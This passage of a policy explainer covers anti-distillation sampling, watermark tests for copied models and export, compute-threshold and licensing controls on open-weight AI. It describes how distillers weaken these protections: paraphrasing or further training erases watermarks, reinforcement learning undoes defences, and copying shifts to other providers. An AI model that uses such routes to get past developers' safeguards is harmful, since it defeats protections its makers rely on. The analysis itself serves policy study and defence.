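where T is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence and Δ(y) estimates how much training on y would harm a student. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling.

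The company can't see a distiller's student, so it estimates the harm on a proxy, a small model of its own with parameters φ. Let q(y) be the proxy's probability for y, and let g be the direction in which changing φ most quickly increases the proxy's loss on a chosen task, such as mathematics. Training on y moves φ along the gradient of log q(y), so the loss changes at a rate proportional to

Δ(y) = g · ∇log q(y)

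Calculating a separate gradient for every possible token would take far too long. But the same quantity is the rate at which log q(y) changes when φ moves along g, so the company can run the proxy twice and compare:

Δ(y) ≈ [log q(y; φ + εg) − log q(y; φ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. Two runs give the estimate for every token at once.

Suppose the teacher gives two sensible continuations probabilities of 0.600 and 0.399, and a nonsensical one 0.001. If λ·Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the other two, the probabilities at T = 1 become about 0.356, 0.643 and 0.002. The defence mostly shifts probability between continuations the teacher might well have written anyway.

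The defense still makes the teacher less accurate. In results reported by *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), one setting lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%, leaving the student worse than with no distillation at all. Making the teacher equally inaccurate by raising its temperature hardly affected the student. The defense therefore harms the student much more than raising the temperature does for the same loss in teacher accuracy, but few customers would pay for a model that had lost that much accuracy.

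Later methods try to reduce this drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites finished traces in a way that people can still follow. The paper reports that traces often contain self-talk, which conveys little reasoning but is hard for a student model to predict. Student models with up to 32 billion parameters learned less from the rewritten traces. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims to keep the reasoning fluent, because unnatural traces make a model less useful to legitimate users.

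A student's later training could undo these defenses, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its tests of antidistillation sampling used a student with only 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion, so the result may not hold for large models. But it makes sense that a student could recover, because reinforcement learning needs only some successful attempts to build on, and the accused companies do a lot of it.

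### Watermarks and tests of origin

A developer who can't prevent distillation may want to prove that it happened. In one common kind of watermark, the service uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and slightly favours green tokens. The division changes at each token, so readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may also learn to favour green tokens.

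To test a suspected student, the developer generates n tokens with it and counts the green ones, k. An unrelated model should produce about half, so the strength of the evidence is

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 51% of 100,000 tokens are green, the z-score is 6.3, which would be extremely unlikely by chance if the tokens were independent. A preference too slight to detect in one answer can therefore be detected across many answers.

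The student's developer can weaken the signal by paraphrasing the text, mixing it with other data or training further. The teacher's developer can also use a hidden test phrase, but it may not survive distillation. In the experiment with secret refusal triggers, students trained on their teachers' text inherited little of the rule. Similar wording is weaker evidence than a match, and even a clear match wouldn't prove that a company had broken its contract, because the company could have picked up marked text from the web or from another model.

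### Does raising the cost do enough?

A company that cannot see Claude's reasoning can still train on other material. Final answers remain visible, and in agentic work they reveal a lot because the model has to send its commands to the customer's computer. Resellers see what their customers send and receive, so a laboratory could buy those records from them. The web also contains many answers from closed models, as DeepSeek found in its own pre-training data.

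Open-weight teacher models such as DeepSeek-R1 show their reasoning in full and provide the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. Companies can also pay human experts to write examples, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, though this costs much more.

Lambert argued in February that fully restricting distillation seemed "almost impossible" when developers can spread their requests over many accounts. If a company offers its best model through an API, he expects others to train on its outputs. The company could offer the model only in its own products, but users could still copy the answers, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will give up its API soon.

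The reply is that defenders don't need to stop all distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power that developer has. If defences make each trace much more expensive, a student may be weaker or arrive months later. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both positions, because a 99% reduction is very large but incomplete.

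This reply works best for skills that require many examples from one unusually strong teacher. It works less well when a thousand traces are enough, or when another company's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. The claim rests mainly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that confirm it, but OpenAI's own figure of 54% for Astra's original safeguards makes it plausible. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences too, and a source told Reuters that Moonshot had switched to models from Google and Meta. One company's defences may therefore mainly shift the copying to its competitors' models.

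### Costs to honest users and researchers

A false-positive rate below 0.1% can still affect many people. Suppose distillers send 1,000 of every million requests, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 distillation requests and 999 legitimate ones. If errors were independent, a coding agent that sent 500 requests a day would have a 39% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked that day. The customer could also be charged for some of the blocked requests.

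Lawful developers also have to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Many programs summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions. Until developers have rewritten their software, they can have the service drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens. A large company can do this work more easily than a start-up, which may also face stricter identity checks.

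Hiding reasoning traces also prevents outside researchers from studying them or building on them as the s1 team did. Some restrictions are hard to notice, and a researcher who doesn't know about one could mistake its effects for a limit of the model. When Fable's classifiers flag possible distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service tells the user. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for describing a separate set of safeguards, on work to develop advanced language models, only in the system card and not in the launch post.

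## What can governments and publishers of open weights still control?

Governments and publishers have the most control over an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. After that they can't recall the copies, but they can still influence who hosts the model, which large organisations use it and how well likely targets of misuse defend themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

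| When | Main tools | What they reach | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Limits on chips and rented computing | Large pre-training runs | Fine-tuning, small distilled models, models that already exist |
| Before release | Testing, staged release, withholding weights | Developers who answer to the government concerned | Developers in other countries |
| At release | Licences and export rules | Companies with a name and revenue | Anonymous users, earlier copies |
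| After release | Rules for hosts and buyers, better defences | Cloud services, contractors, software that someone can patch | Private copies |

### Chips and rented computing

The newest American control on computing is the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers rented chips used to train models for a Chinese company, so the company can't avoid it by hiring a foreign contractor to do the training.

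A court could still find that the department has overstepped its powers. The department used to advise that selling computing power wasn't an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed a bill to do this, but the Senate hasn't.

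The rule allows a company about 750 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence, at one data centre or several linked ones. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ per second. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

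| Job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 7 seconds |
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 46 minutes |
| All of DeepSeek-R1's training, by Epoch's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| The largest Chinese training runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |

The first two times are theoretical, because small jobs don't spread well over so many chips. But the rule can clearly delay the pre-training of a flagship model, though not fine-tuning or distillation. A company could also rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected suppliers. That would be awkward for pre-training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly, but practical for generating training data or tuning many small models.

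Analysts disagree about how much such delays matter. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that well-aimed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models and give the United States time to deploy its own (FDD (2025)). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit China's computing power but predicts that developers will compensate with more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did. Both could be right, because a developer with efficient methods would still benefit from having more chips.

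The United States hasn't applied the controls consistently either. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that by late November senators wanted to use the annual defence bill to ban exports of some of the most powerful chips. A separate House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them.

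### Fine-tuning and compute thresholds

Governments also use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. China's draft export controls and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Compute is useful for this because developers can estimate it before anyone tests the model. It is also a fair guide to the ability of a model trained from scratch, but a poor guide to any ability someone adds afterwards.

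Take a model with 7 billion parameters that a company pre-trains on 2 trillion tokens and a small group then tunes on 50 million:

pre-training: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

tuning: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁸

The tuning takes one forty-thousandth of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who uses more than a third of the original compute to modify a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties for the modification. Here a third is 2.8 × 10²² floating-point operations, so the group would have to tune on about 670 billion tokens to reach it. The base model would fall just short of 10²³ operations, the level at which a model normally starts to count as general-purpose under the guidelines.

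Exempting small groups from the paperwork is sensible, and most of them make harmless changes. But the threshold doesn't distinguish a tax adviser's chatbot from a model whose refusals someone has removed, since both take very little compute. Merging two models takes even less. For big models, the allowance is enormous. A third of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 6.7 × 10²⁴, so a company could use more compute to modify one of the largest Chinese models than DeepSeek used to train R1 from start to finish, by Epoch's estimate, and still not count as a provider.

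Distillation makes the accounting harder. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as part of a model's training compute, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Suppose the group tunes its model on 4.3 billion tokens of R1's output instead. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and R1 activates 37 billion at a time, so the bill is:

writing the data: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) = 3.2 × 10²⁰

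training the student: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²⁰

Counting the compute used to generate the data nearly triples the total, to 5 × 10²⁰ operations, but that is still less than a fiftieth of the one-third threshold. If the group discarded nine traces for every one it kept, the total would reach about an eighth of the threshold. The recital doesn't cover the compute used to train the teacher, which is the source of most of the student's new ability. Training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 50 times as many as pre-training the base model. A regulator could hardly add that to every student's total, because anyone who trained a model on a page of R1's output would then be counted as having a frontier model. A group that buys answers from a closed service can't even calculate the compute used to generate them, since it doesn't know how many parameters the service's model has.

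Thresholds for whole models have a similar weakness. If distillation cuts the computation needed by a factor of three, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ and stay well under China's and California's threshold. Tests of what a model can do, repeated after determined fine-tuning, would be a better basis for rules, though they cost more and give results later.

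### Washington's decision not to ban open weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted every model whose weights were public. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The government never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

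After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Trump administration officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Silicon Valley objected loudly, and the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any of the developers over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

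The administration also left open-weight models out of its new safety tests. In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. On 4 August officials told American companies that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. About a day later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

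Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. The argument is strong because a company can withdraw a closed model if problems emerge after release, whereas testing an open model is useful mainly before release. Closed models reach dangerous abilities first, so testing them still comes first. A voluntary American programme would also have had little influence over Moonshot.

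Congress has several proposals of its own:

- A Senate draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from both parties, would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states keep laws at least as protective. Its sponsors were still revising it on 19 November.
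- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and have the government regularly publicise the risks of models from adversary countries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders hadn't agreed by 1 December on how to organise the work on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

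The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks. The plan depends on finding models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not too revealing of company secrets. The institute concedes that few models may meet all three conditions.

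A law that requires publishers to get a licence could also conflict with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing regime, since it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### Should anyone restrict publication?

The argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall or fix published copies. Anthropic makes this argument most prominently, though it opposes a blanket ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

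In an open letter in July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, warned against "premature restrictions" on open weights that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Lambert also opposes restrictions, citing the value of open models for research and the danger of letting a few companies govern such a powerful technology. Mozilla compares the closed laboratories to the company that once tried to control how people got onto the web. Open weights also help with privacy, because a bank can run a model on its own servers without sending its code to anyone.

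Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that many of the letter's backers also want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, which face price pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI later signed the letter, while reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on Chinese open models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to judge the arguments themselves rather than who signed the letter.

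The argument that open weights help research is easy to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic could have trained Claude with and without biology papers, compared LoRA ranks on it or measured which traits its student models inherit. Most of what the public knows about these subjects comes from open-weight models. The worry about concentration also has a recent example. In June 2026, every user of Claude Fable 5 lost access within a day because of one government letter. However, the best open models also come from a handful of companies, most of them under one government, and few people own the servers needed to run a model as large as K3.

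Much of the disagreement over open weights shrinks when people consider particular models. Researchers, banks and broadcasters benefit mostly from models that are well short of the frontier or have been public for a while, while the serious misuse risk comes mainly from the few strongest. There is therefore a good case for reviewing only those few before publication, rather than banning open weights altogether. Reviewers would still have to decide how much risk justifies blocking publication, and the models that count as the strongest will change from year to year.

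### What publishers hold back

The United States can't stop a Beijing company from publishing a model, but the company can withhold the weights or take precautions before releasing them. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

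By withholding the weights, Alibaba can still monitor Qwen's users, fix the model or publish it later, but it loses some of the developers who made Qwen popular. Removing cyber material from training leaves a useful public model, and Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

Z.ai's two-week delay is a form of staged release. A developer can offer a model through its own service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights once it has seen enough. Two weeks is very short for that, but waiting longer only delays the release, and the developer can still reverse a mistake while the model is available only through its service.

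Bloomberg links the new caution to a government proposal to ban exports of the most dangerous AI tools. Commercial motives may matter just as much for Alibaba, which plans to charge the heaviest users of its open models. American companies are publishing more. Amazon released its first open-weight model in December, when models from Chinese laboratories produced about three-quarters of the text on the model-routing service OpenRouter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

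### China's draft export rules

Beijing has more power than Washington over most of the best open models, because it governs the companies that make them. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. The draft would prohibit some exports outright. These include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents built for settings such as national defence, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Ding and Anderson also list tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks.

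Other advanced models would need a licence, and for these the draft covers the weights themselves. ChinaTalk reads it as applying to a model that passes any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model is known to have reached this.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people call it.

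The parameter test covers large models that the compute test can miss. Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, so it would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. But a developer can avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters or by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

The ranking test is vaguer than the size test and harder to escape. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. If officials used a list like that, the rule could catch cheap, middling models because they were popular. The reports also disagree about which models the tests cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking tests would apply only to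 models trained on "important data", which would exempt many more.

China's draft export controls would not ban open weights. They exclude technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the restrictions would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. But putting a covered model in data centres abroad would count as an export, though automatic licences would be possible where the Chinese provider owns the machines.

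Developers would therefore find it easier to sell access than to publish weights, and officials would gain the power to refuse a release. That power would not cover models published before the rule is final, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive to rush large releases. An interim duty to register exports took effect immediately. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

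### What a licence can enforce

The licence is the last condition a publisher can attach. MIT and Apache 2.0 licences ask for little more than keeping the copyright notice. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert lists the conditions that newer custom licences add:

| Model | Condition |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that host it as a service need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Products with over 100 million users or $20 million a month must display its name |
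| GLM-5.3 | Companies above $10 billion in revenue need a security review |
| MiniMax M3 | A separate agreement above $20 million a year, plus a policy on acceptable use |

These terms mostly protect the publisher's income. They could work reasonably well for Kimi K3, because the few companies able to host it at scale have lawyers and are easy to find. Z.ai's term is more unusual. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, had an MIT licence with no such condition. However, reviewing very large companies would do little to prevent misuse such as hacking into ministries, which $10 billion companies rarely do.

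Rules against harmful use have the same problem. A licence won't deter a hacker who is already committing a crime. Lambert adds that the naming requirements have mostly not been followed, and that courts haven't tested much of the rest. Google's old Gemma licence let the company restrict use remotely, but Google had no way to do so on a private copy. Gemma 4 has an ordinary Apache licence.

### Hosts and buyers

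Once copies of the weights exist, the best place to look for misuse is at the companies that host models for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should focus on these access providers instead of the weights. A host can monitor users of an open model just as it can users of a closed one, and most people who use the largest models go through a host. But a model small enough to run on a laptop needs no host, and distillation keeps transferring abilities from large models to small ones.

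Just Security warns against going further and requiring everyone who shares an open model to check who their users are. That would destroy open access and wouldn't help against domestic misuse.

Governments can also decide what they buy. The Department of Homeland Security has kept DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban would protect agencies from hidden faults in the models they use, but not from attackers who use the same models against them.

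The chairmen's seven-month investigation also showed how hard such models are to track. Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot base model, and Airbnb uses an Alibaba model in customer support. A contractor could be running a Chinese model under an American name without knowing it.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, governments and defenders will have some warning. Governments can test current closed models to estimate what anyone will be able to download months later. Defenders can fix security flaws before comparable open models are released, as those with early access to Claude Mythos Preview did.

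How much the time is worth depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders need d days to find a flaw and publish a patch, and the number of unpatched systems then halves every h days. When an open model catches up after L days, the share still exposed is

2^(−(L − d)/h)

With d = 60 and h = 30, a lag of two months leaves every system exposed on the day the open model arrives. A lag of four months leaves 25% exposed, and a lag of seven months leaves about 3%. These values of d and h are only illustrative, but exposure does fall steeply as the lag grows. A difference of a few months, which is about as much as the published estimates of the lag disagree, can determine whether the harm is minor or disastrous.

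The argument also assumes that attackers wait for open weights, but CrowdStrike found several groups already using Claude. It assumes that the right defenders get access, but Anthropic's programme covered only selected organisations, and a small hospital or town council may depend on the open models that others want to delay. Finally, it assumes that someone can repair the target. Software companies can issue a patch in days, whereas factories run machines for decades after the last update. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and four months would hardly be enough to begin preparing for a biological threat.

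Government controls on chips and distillation can lengthen the lag a little, which may be their most useful effect. Just Security concedes that export controls may gain time, though it doubts that they can determine who leads. The extra months help only if someone uses them to find flaws, install patches and replace equipment that can't be patched.
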